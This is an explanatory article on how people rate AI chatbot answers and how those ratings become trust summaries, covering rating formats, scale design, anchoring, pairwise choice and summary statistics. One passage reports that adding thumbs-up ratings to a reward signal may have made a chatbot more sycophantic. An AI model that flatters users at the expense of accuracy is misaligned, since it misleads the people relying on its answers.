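# Crowd ratings of AI chatbot answers and the trust summaries built from them

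## How people rate chatbot answers, and what the ratings are for

An AI chatbot is a program that replies to typed questions in ordinary language. Common chatbots run on large language models, which produce text by predicting the next words from patterns in a very large body of existing writing. Their answers tend to read well whether or not they are right, so companies and researchers ask people to score them. People may agree or disagree with a statement, pick a number, award stars or press a thumbs-up button. The scores are then reduced to a trust summary, which is a figure, star count or label indicating how far readers can trust the chatbot.

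Most of the rating methods are older than chatbots. Psychologists developed the agree-or-disagree format in the 1930s, and a widely used questionnaire about trust in automated machines dates from 2000.

### One answer, from prompt to published score

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment for which the researchers prepared screenshots of conversations with a chatbot on a phone. In one of them, the prompt (the text the user types) is a school physics problem that asks for the acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed over a frictionless surface by a force of 4 newtons. The chatbot's answer opens with Newton's second law, lists the force and the mass, and arrives at 8 metres per second squared.

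The raters were 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least once a month, drawn from the polling company YouGov's online panel. Each looked at one screenshot for at least 30 seconds and then answered several questions. One was "How much would you trust the responses from this AI chatbot?", with replies from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Very much").

Suppose, as a constructed example, that ten participants rate the physics answer and give it two 5s, five 4s, two 3s and one 2. The survey software stores each digit, but not whether the participant checked the arithmetic or simply liked the layout. A publisher could print a listing, which shows the individual ratings or the count at each level. It could also print the average, 3.8 out of 5, round that to four stars, or write "trusted by 7 in 10 raters". Readers of any of these learn that the raters were favourable, but not that the question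 was about physics or that the correct acceleration is 2.

### The rating formats

Four formats account for most of the scores that later turn into trust summaries. The sample questions in the table are constructed.

| Format | Sample question | What the software stores |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "I trust this answer." Strongly disagree, disagree, neither agree nor disagree, agree, strongly agree | 1 to 5 |
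| Numeric scale | "How much do you trust this answer, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (completely)?" | 1 to 10 |
| Stars | "Rate this answer", above five empty stars | The number of stars |
| Thumbs | Two buttons under the answer, often with no question | Up, down or nothing |

In the agreement format, every level has its own words. A numeric scale usually has words only at the ends, so each rater decides what a 7 means. Stars come from product reviews and often have no words at all. In practice, these formats overlap. The trust question in the YouGov experiment has five levels, like an agreement item, but it is a short numeric scale because it has no statement to agree with and has words only at 1 and 5. A single session can also mix formats. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which compares tools for judging whether AI answers are true, had participants rate their trust on seven levels and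 their mental workload on a 21-position slider.

A rater can also make a pairwise choice, picking the better of two answers without scoring either. Rating questions vary in wording and number of levels, and also in what the rater is judging. In the YouGov experiment, the accuracy question was about "the response" on the screen, while the trust question was about the chatbot's responses in general. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of when people check what a chatbot tells them, responded to the statement "I can trust AI chatbots", which covers all chatbots. The results are all numbers labelled "trust" or "accuracy", but a chart that put them side by side would be comparing ratings of one answer, one chatbot and chatbots in general.

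### Who does the rating

Crowd workers are people whom researchers recruit and pay online to rate answers, usually to questions the workers did not ask. *Trust Me on This* (2026) recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Of the 50 workers who took a qualifying test, 36 passed by getting at least four of five questions right. Twenty-one of them went on to do the real task, in which they judged whether they trusted an answer more with or without an explanation. The study cost $316, of which Amazon took $68, and four workers earned a $2 bonus for thoughtful comments. To check that workers were reading, the researchers also asked them which topics each answer covered, and they got this right in 425 of 600 cases. The paper counts that as high data quality, though it also means that workers had misread the answer they were rating in more than a quarter of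 cases.

Users rate answers to their own questions, so they know what they meant to ask and whether the reply helped them, while a crowd worker has to guess. But users are often poorly placed to judge whether an answer is correct, since many of them asked because they did not know. Some user ratings come from buttons in the product and others from surveys. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) surveyed university students, who rated OpenAI's ChatGPT on several aspects of trust, such as its expertise and ease of use.

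Experts can judge the content of answers. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked four practising physicians to assess 150 answers to patients' questions by GPT-3, an older model that OpenAI released in 2020. Each physician marked an answer's accuracy as Yes, Maybe or No, worth 3, 2 and 1 points. Fifty-six percent of the answers received at least 10 of the 12 possible points, which counted as highly accurate. But the physicians were not neutral. Those who could see which answers came from AI rated them less accurate than doctors' answers, while six other physicians who rated the same material without knowing the source showed no significant difference between the two.

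### What the ratings are for

Developers use ratings to compare versions of a chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes how the company gives a promising new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. The company looks at thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

Ratings are also used in training as a reward signal, a number that the model is adjusted to increase. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its reward signals. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

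Advising the public is the most demanding use of ratings. A developer who compares two versions needs to know only which one scored higher under the same conditions. But a person who reads "3.8 out of 5" is deciding whether to act on a new answer that no rater has seen, and the question may be nothing like the ones in the test. Some researchers do turn ratings into something close to a verdict. *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot* (2026) reports a study in which domain experts rated a chatbot that helps people draw up models of work processes. The researchers combined 1-to-5 agreement ratings into a single trust score of 48.8 percent, below the suggested threshold of 60 percent for acceptable trust. The same experts' ratings gave the tool a usability score of 67.2, just under the chatbot benchmark of 68. A reader who saw only the usability score would have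 had a much better impression of the tool.

### Likert items and Likert scales

The agreement format comes from the American social psychologist Rensis Likert, who described it in 1932. Likert distinguished items from scales. A Likert item is one statement that people answer on ordered levels of agreement, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Strictly, a Likert scale is the combined score of several such items on one subject, usually eight or more. "I trust this answer" is therefore an item, although many writers now call any 1-to-5 rating a Likert scale.

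Researchers use several statements because each has its quirks, and averaging the replies cancels some of them out. For example, someone may be reluctant to say that they "trust" a machine but readily call it dependable. *The Decision to Verify* used four statements, each with seven levels of agreement: that AI chatbots are reliable, that the participant can trust them, that they have integrity and that they are dependable. The average was 3.43, a little below the midpoint of 4. On a similar scale for warmth, the chatbot's answers scored 5.22, so participants found the answers friendly but did not have much trust in chatbots.

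To check that the statements belong together, researchers commonly report Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items it is

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

When people who give one item a high score also give the others high scores, the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and alpha is close to 1. The four trust items had an alpha of 0.93. If their variances are about equal, their average correlation is roughly 0.77. Alpha measures how consistent the items are with each other, not whether raters agree. If half the raters scored every item 1 and the other half scored every item 7, alpha would be 1.

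Researchers who want a single trust score have to reverse the replies to negative statements before averaging. The Trust in Automation Scale, the 12-item questionnaire from 2000, includes the statement "The system is deceptive". On seven levels, a reply of 2 to that statement is favourable, so it becomes 8 − 2 = 6. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* used this kind of reverse coding. Twelve items are too many to ask after every answer, and *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) tested a three-item version, which participants later filled in for *To Believe or Not To Believe*. Multi-item scales are still far from universal. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* cites a review of automation research that counted 30 trust scales and found that researchers most often made up their own measure, in many cases a single question.

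### Ordinal and interval numbers

Every format produces a number, and how much that number means depends on how people assigned it. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, drew the distinctions between scales that statisticians and psychologists still use. On an ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of mineral hardness, the numbers give only an order. Replacing them with other numbers in the same order loses no information, so the levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could just as well be 1, 2, 3, 7, 20.

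On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in what is being measured. Temperature in Celsius is the standard example. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps remain equal in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. The only permissible changes to the scale have the form x′ = ax + b, where a is positive and changes the size of the unit, and b moves the zero point.

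A single 1-to-5 trust rating is ordinal, which means that a 4 is above a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. For example, a rater might give 3 when they have no view, 4 when they would use the answer in their homework, and 5 only when they would take a medicine because of it. For this rater, the step from 4 to 5 is much larger than the step from 3 to 4. A 1-to-10 scale doesn't guarantee equal steps either. Stevens warned that averages of ordinal scores are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, but he conceded that psychologists often got fruitful results from them.

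Neither kind of scale has a true zero, so a rating of 4 does not mean twice as much trust as a 2. Converting ratings to percentages can hide this. If a researcher divides 1-to-5 scores by 5, the midpoint of 3 becomes 60 percent, but if the researcher counts 1 as zero, it becomes 50 percent. The process-modelling tool's 48.8 percent therefore does not mean that the experts trusted about half of what it produced.

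### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

Trust is the rater's willingness to rely on the chatbot even though it might be wrong. Trustworthiness is whether the chatbot deserves that reliance. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* names two main components of trustworthiness: ability (how well the system performs) and integrity (whether it operates fairly and in line with the user's goals).

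The physics answer shows how rated accuracy can differ from actual accuracy. Newton's law gives force as mass times acceleration, so the acceleration is 4 / 2 = 2 metres per second squared. The wrong answer multiplies where it should divide, but it otherwise looks like the correct version that other participants saw, naming the same law and using much the same layout. The experiment also covered the care of a house plant and the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Across the three topics, participants rated the accuracy of wrong answers at 3.63 out of 5 on average and that of correct answers at 3.78. Warren and colleagues then told them whether the answer was right. Among participants whose screenshot had included some sign of the chatbot's confidence, trust fell by 1.42 points if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 if it was right. The participants had only a screenshot and nothing at stake,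 and people who needed the answer might have checked the calculation.

Raters respond to trustworthiness when they can see it. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, 270 people read short descriptions of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly, and they gave far higher trust scores to the systems that performed well. A chatbot's answer seldom comes with a description of how well the system performs. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) point out that a language model composes text from a statistical summary of its training data and cannot trace that text back to the sources, so users have to check it themselves.

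The word "calibration" has two uses in this field. Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust answers and how often those answers are right. People act on errors when they trust answers too much and miss out on help when they trust them too little. Rater calibration means getting raters to use the scale the same way, or adjusting their scores to correct for differences in how they use it. It is needed when two people think equally well of an answer but one gives it a 4 and the other a 3. Ten raters who all gave the physics answer a 4 would need no rater calibration, but their trust would still be badly calibrated.

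## The question and the scale

Every rating depends on the form people fill in as well as the answer they are judging. The YouGov experiment showed people one screenshot and asked about trust directly, using a five-point scale with labels only at the two ends. Changing any of these choices could have moved the average, and survey researchers have studied most of the errors that can result.

### A statement or a direct question

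A publisher can measure trust with a Likert item, which asks raters how much they agree with a statement such as "I trust this answer", or with a direct question, such as "How much do you trust this answer?" The Likert item is easier to design, because the same labels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" fit any statement. But it takes more effort to answer. The rater has to decide how much they trust the answer and then how well the statement describes that. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, a review of survey research, reports that direct questions gave better measurements in several studies. It gives the example of asking "How good or bad is your health?" instead of asking whether people agree that their health is good.

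Likert items are also prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes one explanation, in which people automatically accept a statement as they take it in and reject it only if they then reconsider. Reconsidering takes effort, so a tired or unmotivated rater may skip it. Crowd workers paid a fixed fee per task also have a reason to skip it, because they earn more by working faster. When the statement is "I trust this answer", acquiescence raises the trust score.

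*Clusters of cultures*, which compares survey answers across Europe, cites research that found more acquiescence in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England, and more among older and less educated people. If one chatbot's raters live in Italy and another's in Germany, differences in acquiescence alone may produce a gap between the two average ratings.

Researchers can cancel much of this bias by pairing favourable statements with unfavourable ones. Suppose a rater is neutral about an answer, which would be a 3 on a five-level scale, but tends to agree one level too much. This rater gives a 4 to both "This answer is reliable" and "This answer is misleading". Reversing the second score gives 6 − 4 = 2, which brings the average to the correct value of 3. Two favourable statements would have produced a 4. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2*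 examines a personality questionnaire with this balanced design. The balance protected the total scores, but replies to individual statements were still biased. A trust summary based on one Likert item has no second statement to offset the bias.

### The number of points and their labels

A scale with too few points hides differences that raters can see. On a three-point scale, a flawless answer and one with a small slip may both get the top score. With too many points, raters have to choose between numbers that mean the same to them, such as 63 and 66. *How continuous is continuous enough?* lists heavier mental effort and more response errors among the drawbacks of such scales.

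Researchers disagree about how many points a rating scale should have. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* summarises an influential review by Cox, who considered two or three points too few and saw no benefit in more than nine. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* gives four to seven as the usual recommendation. *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales* cites an analysis of health questionnaires that settled on four to six, because the analysts typically had to merge points when a scale had more than six.

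Some evidence favours longer scales. In *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, reliability was 0.64 to 0.67 with four points and 0.72 to 0.82 with eleven. But part of such a gain can be spurious, because people's habits, such as favouring one region of the scale, repeat from question to question and make their replies look consistent. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* cites an estimate that unsuitable use of the scale accounts for up to 25 percent of the variation in scores, and a study in which habits had a larger effect on a six-point scale than on a four-point one.

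Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran an experiment closer to chatbot ratings. Twelve graduate students scored 150 items three times, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, in random order. The items came from six collections and included open-ended answers, summaries and judgments about toxic language. The reliability of the students' average scores was 0.957 on the 0–5 scale, 0.941 on 0–10 and 0.953 on 0–100, or roughly 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for a single student. Most of the dip at 0–10 came from the six men, whose reliability as a group was 0.836 on that scale and about 0.90 on the other two. The six women's reliability was 0.92 or higher on all three. In groups that small, one or two people could have caused the dip.

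The paper recommends the 0–5 scale, but for a different purpose. On that scale, the students' average scores were closest to those of AI models that rated the same items. The students could use fractions on every scale, so they could give a 3.7 out of 5 as easily as a 74 out of 100. The experiment therefore tested the range of the numbers rather than how many choices a rater has. The study did not include crowd workers, who often have to pick a whole number and might react differently.

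Many raters use only some of the points on a long scale. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, gave crowd workers a slider from 0 to 100, and 60 percent of the scores were multiples of 5, although only 21 of the 101 positions are. Other raters avoid the extremes. Someone who never gives the lowest or highest score has three levels left on a 1-to-5 scale and eight on a 1-to-10 scale. A longer scale therefore loses less information to this habit, even if its finest steps are mostly noise.

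Labelling the levels with words can make them clearer, but the words have meanings of their own. On a hypothetical scale of "poor, fair, good, very good, excellent", three of the five words are favourable and the middle one is "good", so a rater who finds an answer merely acceptable has to choose a level below the middle. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) warn that positive and negative labels are often not true opposites and that supposedly neutral ones can have a specific meaning. Their own scale has words only at the ends, which avoids the problem but leaves the numbers in between undefined.

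A midpoint lets raters express a neutral view, and Cox recommended an odd number of points wherever a neutral position makes sense. But a 3 on a five-point scale can also come from someone who can't judge, such as a participant who rates the physics answer without remembering Newton's second law. An even number of points forces this person to lean one way, so the rating looks like an opinion they don't have. A separate "I can't tell" button would distinguish these participants from neutral raters.

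### Sliders and displayed numbers

A slider's handle also needs a starting position, which can pull answers towards it. If that position is a valid score, the software can't tell a rater who agreed with it from one who skipped the question. Siro and colleagues started their slider at 0 and called this neutral, but 0 was also the worst possible score. *Measurement error is lower for visual analogue scales than for slider scales* reports less error with plain lines that people click once than with sliders. Earlier studies also found that more people abandoned surveys with sliders than surveys with separate options, especially people with less education. Tick marks along the line can also attract answers, according to *Slider versus Likert scales*, although people give precise and consistent replies with sliders on touchscreens.

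Anchoring, the pull of a number that people have just seen, complicates one of the best-known comparisons of rating formats for chatbots. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) took 50 conversations from Reddit and had three small chatbots of the time write replies. Crowd workers judged the replies on readability and coherence, meaning how well they fitted the conversation. Each of the four rating designs had 40 workers.

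In the first design, workers used a six-point scale. In the second, they saw a human reply with a value of 100 and rated each chatbot reply against it by typing a number from 0 to 999. The third was the same except that a formula set the human reply's value. In the fourth, workers ranked the replies from best to worst. Workers in the second and third designs typed their ratings rather than using a slider, though these ratings are often described as a continuous scale.

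| Design | Agreement on readability | Agreement on coherence | Correlation between readability and coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Number relative to 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Number relative to a calculated value | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Ranking | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The agreement figures are intraclass correlations, which approach 1 as raters' scores coincide. Santhanam and Shaikh concluded that the typed numbers gave the most consistent ratings, though they did not mark the 0.95 as statistically significant. The last column shows that readability and coherence scores were almost unrelated on the six-point scale, but rose and fell together when a reference value was on the screen. Workers may have agreed more because they rated each reply in relation to the displayed number, without separating the two qualities much. The researchers also named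 anchoring as a likely factor.

In a second experiment, reported in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) had 77 crowd workers type scores for chatbot replies. Some saw a human reply with a value of 100 as a reference, and the others did not. When both questions were on one screen, the average score was 58.92 without the reference and 72.94 with it, and agreement on readability rose from 0.74 to 0.92. With one question per screen, the average rose less, from 61.25 to 69.02.

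Workers always saw the number and the human reply together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. But a good human reply might be expected to make the chatbots look worse, and the scores went up, which suggests that the number raised them. If everyone's scores drift towards 100, they also become more alike, so high agreement in the 2019 experiment does not prove that the format measured quality better. Ratings could also drift towards a chatbot's current average, and become more alike, if the rating page displays that average beside the buttons.

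### One overall question or several

An overall question such as "How good was this chatbot?" leaves each rater to decide what counts. One may reward friendliness and another accuracy, and readers can't tell which from the score. Asking about each quality separately shows how raters judged each one, but it makes the form longer.

Ji and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate ten chatbots, built from older neural-network models, on seven Likert items. After sending a chatbot at least ten messages, workers marked their agreement, from 0 to 100, that it was interesting, fun, consistent, fluent, repetitive, obviously a chatbot and on topic. The researchers reversed the scores for "repetitive" and "obviously a chatbot", adjusted for how high or low each worker tended to score, and averaged the results.

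The researchers also checked the workers by using a deliberately bad chatbot that replied at random with garbled sentences. Each worker held six conversations, one of them with this chatbot, and the researchers excluded anyone who did not score it significantly lower than the others. In the first run, 173 of 249 workers passed. When the researchers repeated the run with the same set-up, 139 of 248 passed.

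The chatbots' overall averages in the two runs had a correlation of 0.969, where 1 would mean that they lined up perfectly. Each average in the first run was based on more than 100 conversations. Individual workers were much less consistent, and the correlation between the ratings of two workers who passed the check was most often between 0.6 and 0.7. The experiment had no group that used a shorter scale, so it can't show that the 0-to-100 format made the averages stable. The stability may be mostly due to filtering the workers and collecting many ratings.

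A chatbot's overall average can hide a weak score on a single item. One chatbot was the least repetitive of the ten and finished fourth overall, but it scored below the workers' usual level for staying on topic. Scores for being obviously a chatbot were less repeatable than the other scores, with a correlation of only 0.646 between runs. None of the seven items measured whether what the chatbot said was true, so the result is a repeatable score for pleasant conversation. A publisher would need other questions to measure trust.

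Raters do not always keep several questions apart, as the scores for readability and coherence showed, but seeing the questions together can also help them do so. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had crowd workers talk to versions of BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook's AI laboratory. When workers could mark each reply as engaging, human-like or interesting on the same screen, they marked 70 percent of the main version's replies as engaging and 70 percent as human-like, but only 44 percent as interesting. In another task, workers answered just one of the three questions in each comparison, and the results were much the same for all three. The researchers suspect that seeing the questions side by side helped workers distinguish them.

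### How much of the conversation raters see

A crowd worker's rating can depend on how much of the conversation the form displays. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) tested this in *Context Does Matter* with 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Workers treated the recommender as the system and judged whether its reply was relevant and useful after seeing none, part or all of the preceding conversation.

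Workers who saw no earlier messages rated more replies as relevant and more as useful. The researchers attribute this to workers giving a reply the benefit of the doubt when they had no evidence against it. For example, a comedy recommendation looks fine to someone who can't see that the user asked for something else. Agreement on relevance rose from 0.53 with no context to 0.70 with the full conversation, but agreement on usefulness fell from 0.64 to 0.56. Workers shown only the user's first request rated replies about as consistently as workers shown the whole conversation, and had much less to read.

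Workers also score an answer differently when they can see the user's next message. In their slider experiment, Siro and colleagues showed this message to some workers and hid it from others. The median usefulness score was 70 without the message and 56 with it, because a user might reply that they had already seen the film or disliked one of its actors. The median relevance score fell from 71 to 65, while the median interestingness score rose from 37 to 50. Showing the message also raised the correlation between the workers' usefulness scores and two experts' satisfaction ratings from 0.55 to 0.66.

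The user's next message is good evidence of whether they liked an answer, but poor evidence of whether it was correct. Some workers gave high relevance scores to recommendations that did not fit the request, simply because the user had accepted them. Workers might well have given the wrong acceleration in the physics problem a higher score if the user had thanked the chatbot for it.

When raters judge a whole conversation at once, the last part seems to influence them most. Smith and colleagues compared the marks workers gave each reply with the score from 1 to 5 they gave at the end. Marks for later replies tended to predict the final score better than marks for earlier ones. A mistake in the first reply may therefore lower a chatbot's final score less than the same mistake in the last.

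### Scoring against choosing

A pairwise choice avoids many of these difficulties because the rater does not have to score either answer. Scores can also drift. Smith and colleagues found that their 1-to-5 scores depended heavily on the day they collected them, perhaps because different workers were online.

To turn choices into scores, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives answers A and B the scores a and b so that

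probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

If raters choose A 73 percent of the time, a − b is about 1. Scores of 1 and 0 fit that result as well as scores of 101 and 100, because the formula uses only the difference. A publisher can't learn from choices alone whether both answers are good or both are dangerous, so those choices can't establish the level of trust that a trust summary claims to report.

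Smith and colleagues also examined which format best detects differences between chatbots. They compared the main version of BlenderBot with three others: one that could give shorter replies, one with far fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one without special training on dialogue. The table shows how often the main version won on the question of which chatbot workers would prefer for a long conversation. For the two formats in which workers did not choose directly between chatbots, the researchers simulated contests by drawing ratings at random. A win rate of 50 percent would mean no difference.

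| Rating method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against no dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice after each reply | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choice between conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choice between conversations each chatbot held with itself | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Marks for each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Score from 1 to 5 at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |

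No method was best for all three comparisons. Choosing after each reply worked very well for the chatbot without dialogue training, whose replies often made little sense in context, but it detected no difference between the large and small models. Scores did slightly better there, although there may have been little to detect, since earlier tests had found no significant difference between these two. All the pairwise methods strongly favoured the longer replies, probably because a difference in length is obvious when two texts are side by side. That counts as sensitivity if longer replies are better, but in a rating of trustworthiness it could just as easily be a bias.

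Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether scoring answers and choosing between them lead to the same verdict, using answers by Alpaca-7B, a small language model from that year. Thirteen crowd workers scored single answers from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the same answers in pairs and either chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three workers' judgments for each item and converted the scores into choices, so that an answer scored 5 beat one scored 4.

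People's scores and choices gave different results for 59.4 percent of 500 pairs. The paper's introduction says 58 percent, but its detailed results show that this figure is for an AI model that did the same tasks. Most of the differences involved a tie. For 27.5 percent of the pairs, the scores were equal but the choices favoured one answer, and for 17.5 percent, the scores favoured one answer but the choices were tied. For another 14.2 percent, the scores favoured one answer and the choices the other. That is about a third of the pairs for which neither method produced a tie. Ties were common in the scores partly because about 80 percent of the answers scored above 4 and workers gave a great many 7s, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones.

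Different workers did the two tasks, so some of the mismatch comes from differences between people rather than formats. Bansal and colleagues also compared one worker's choices with those of three others doing the same task, giving half a point when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7 percent. By the same rule, scores and choices agreed 40.6 + 45.0 / 2 = 63.1 percent of the time. Three workers' combined judgment is steadier than one worker's, so if the format had no effect, agreement between scores and choices should probably have been higher. Even so, much of the 59.4 percent mismatch looks like ordinary disagreement between people.

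The workers' comments suggest that the format had some effect. In one example, workers who chose between two answers liked the denser one and found the other dull. Workers who scored the answers separately marked the denser one down for being dense and not following the instructions.

People do not always make the same choice twice, even when the format stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of AI answers and repeated 75 of the comparisons in a second session. They preferred the same answer in 68.0 percent of cases. This rose to 73.9 percent when they had first rated the answer "much better", but fell to 58.6 percent when they had rated it "slightly better", not far above the 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers then used only the strong preferences to test their models.

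Close pairs also account for much of the conflict between scores and choices. Bansal and colleagues found that the two answers' scores were further apart when both methods picked the same winner. Over a wider range of quality, the methods can agree well. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), experts' direct scores for one set of texts correlated at 0.85 with scores calculated from people's pairwise choices. Those texts were not chatbot answers, but the result fits the other findings. Either format will separate a very good answer from a very bad one, and the choice of format matters most when the answers are close in quality.

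The format can also decide which of two models comes out ahead. Bansal and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo both score answers and choose between them. They trained one program on the scores and another on the choices, then used each program to pick the best of 64 answers by Alpaca. Crowd workers compared the picks with answers by OpenAI's DaVinci-003. When the workers made pairwise choices, Alpaca's unselected answers won 33.9 percent of the time. The program trained on scores raised this to 39.2 percent, and the one trained on choices raised it to 45.1 percent. When the workers gave scores instead, the program trained on scores produced the larger gain, 5.0 points against 4.3. Under each evaluation method, the program trained on the same kind of feedback did better, although the 0.7-point gap under scoring is too small to be strong evidence. The gap under pairwise choice was almost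 six points, so a developer who trains a chatbot on choices may get a better result from a comparison that also uses choices.

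## Averages, medians, star counts and listings

A publisher usually wants to summarize the raters' scores in a single figure. Suppose 20 people rate chatbot A and 20 rate chatbot B on the statement "I trust this chatbot's answers", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A receives four 3s, twelve 4s and four 5s, so nobody distrusts it, but few are enthusiastic. B receives four 1s, four 4s and twelve 5s, so most of its raters are enthusiastic, but one in five strongly disagrees with the statement.

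| Summary | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Mean rounded to whole stars | 4 stars | 4 stars |
| Median | 4 | 5 |
| Share giving 5 | 20% | 60% |
| Share giving 4 or more | 80% | 80% |
| Share giving 3 or more | 100% | 80% |
| Listing (number of 1s, 2s, 3s, 4s, 5s) | 0, 0, 4, 12, 4 | 4, 0, 0, 4, 12 |

Depending on the row a publisher prints, the chatbots are equal, B is better or A is better.

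### What each figure keeps and drops

The mean is the sum of the ratings divided by their number, which is 80 / 20 = 4 for both chatbots. Changing any one of the 20 ratings by one level changes the mean by 0.05. But high ratings can offset low ones. Each of B's 1s is three levels below the mean, and three 5s make up for it. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread, would distinguish the chatbots (0.63 for A and 1.55 for B), though many readers would need an explanation of it.

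Rounding the mean to stars loses more information. With whole stars, means of 3.5 and 4.4 both become four stars, while 4.4 and 4.5 differ by a full star. Half stars make the jumps smaller but don't separate A from B, whose means are identical before rounding.

The median is the middle rating when the ratings are sorted, or the midpoint of the middle two if there is an even number. It depends almost entirely on order, so it suits ordinal scores better than the mean does. But it doesn't reflect how low the lowest ratings are. B's median would still be 5 if nine of its 20 raters had given it a 1 and the other eleven a 5. The median can also shift sharply when a few ratings change slightly. If three of B's raters changed their 5s to 4s, the median would drop from 5 to 4, while the mean would only fall from 4.0 to 3.85.

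Medians also tie often, because a five-point scale has so few values. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) had AI models write consensus statements for groups of people, who rated how much they agreed with each statement. The researchers compared the models by each group's median rating and left ties out of the win rates.

The share of high scores is easy to understand and requires no assumption about how far apart the levels are, but it requires a cut-off. B wins if only 5s count, A and B tie if 4s count as well, and A wins if 3s count too. A publisher who chooses the cut-off after seeing the ratings can therefore decide which one wins.

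The mean combines all of these shares. On a 1-to-5 scale,

mean = 1 + share giving 2 or more + share giving 3 or more + share giving 4 or more + share giving 5.

The sum for A is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.2, and for B it is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6. A leads by 20 percentage points at two of the cut-offs and B leads by 40 percentage points at one. These leads cancel only because the formula gives every cut-off the same weight, which assumes that the steps between levels are equal.

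Only the listing lets a reader work out all the other rows in the table. It also shows how many people gave ratings, which a bare "4.0" does not. But it takes up more room and leaves readers to decide how much B's four 1s should matter. It also doesn't show why those people gave a 1. B may have failed on a particular kind of question, or the four may be strict raters.

### When the steps decide the winner

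Because the scores are ordinal, any increasing set of numbers could replace 1 to 5. Using 1, 2, 3, 7 and 20 gives A a mean of 8.8 and B a mean of 13.6. If a 1 means that the chatbot said something dangerous, a publisher might prefer −5, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gives A a mean of 4.0 and B a mean of 2.8.

The condition for A to win is simple. If v1 to v5 are the values of the five levels, A has the higher mean when

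v3 − v1 > 2 × (v5 − v4).

A wins if the distance from "strongly disagree" to "neutral" is more than twice the distance from "agree" to "strongly agree". If the steps between ratings are equal, both amounts are 2, so A and B tie. A reader who wants to avoid bad answers would probably rank A higher, and one who wants the best typical answer would rank B higher.

For some pairs of chatbots, the same one has the higher mean whatever values the rating levels are given, as long as higher levels get higher values. This happens when its share of ratings at or above each level is never smaller than the other's and is larger for at least one level. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance. *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) recommends checking for it before comparing summary figures. Without it, the paper argues, switching from means to medians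 or ranks does not help, because each still reduces the comparison to one dimension.

Their clearest real example is a Pew Research Center survey from March 2020, in which more than 11,000 Americans rated how President Trump and their elected state officials were responding to the coronavirus. Trump received more ratings of "excellent", 24 percent against 21, but also far more of "poor", 32 percent against 8. If "excellent" counts as 4 and "poor" as 1, the means are about 2.4 for Trump and 2.8 for the state officials, which puts the officials ahead but doesn't show that the ratings are polarised. When the researchers separated respondents by party, the ambiguity disappeared. At every level, Republicans rated Trump above their state officials and Democrats rated him below them.

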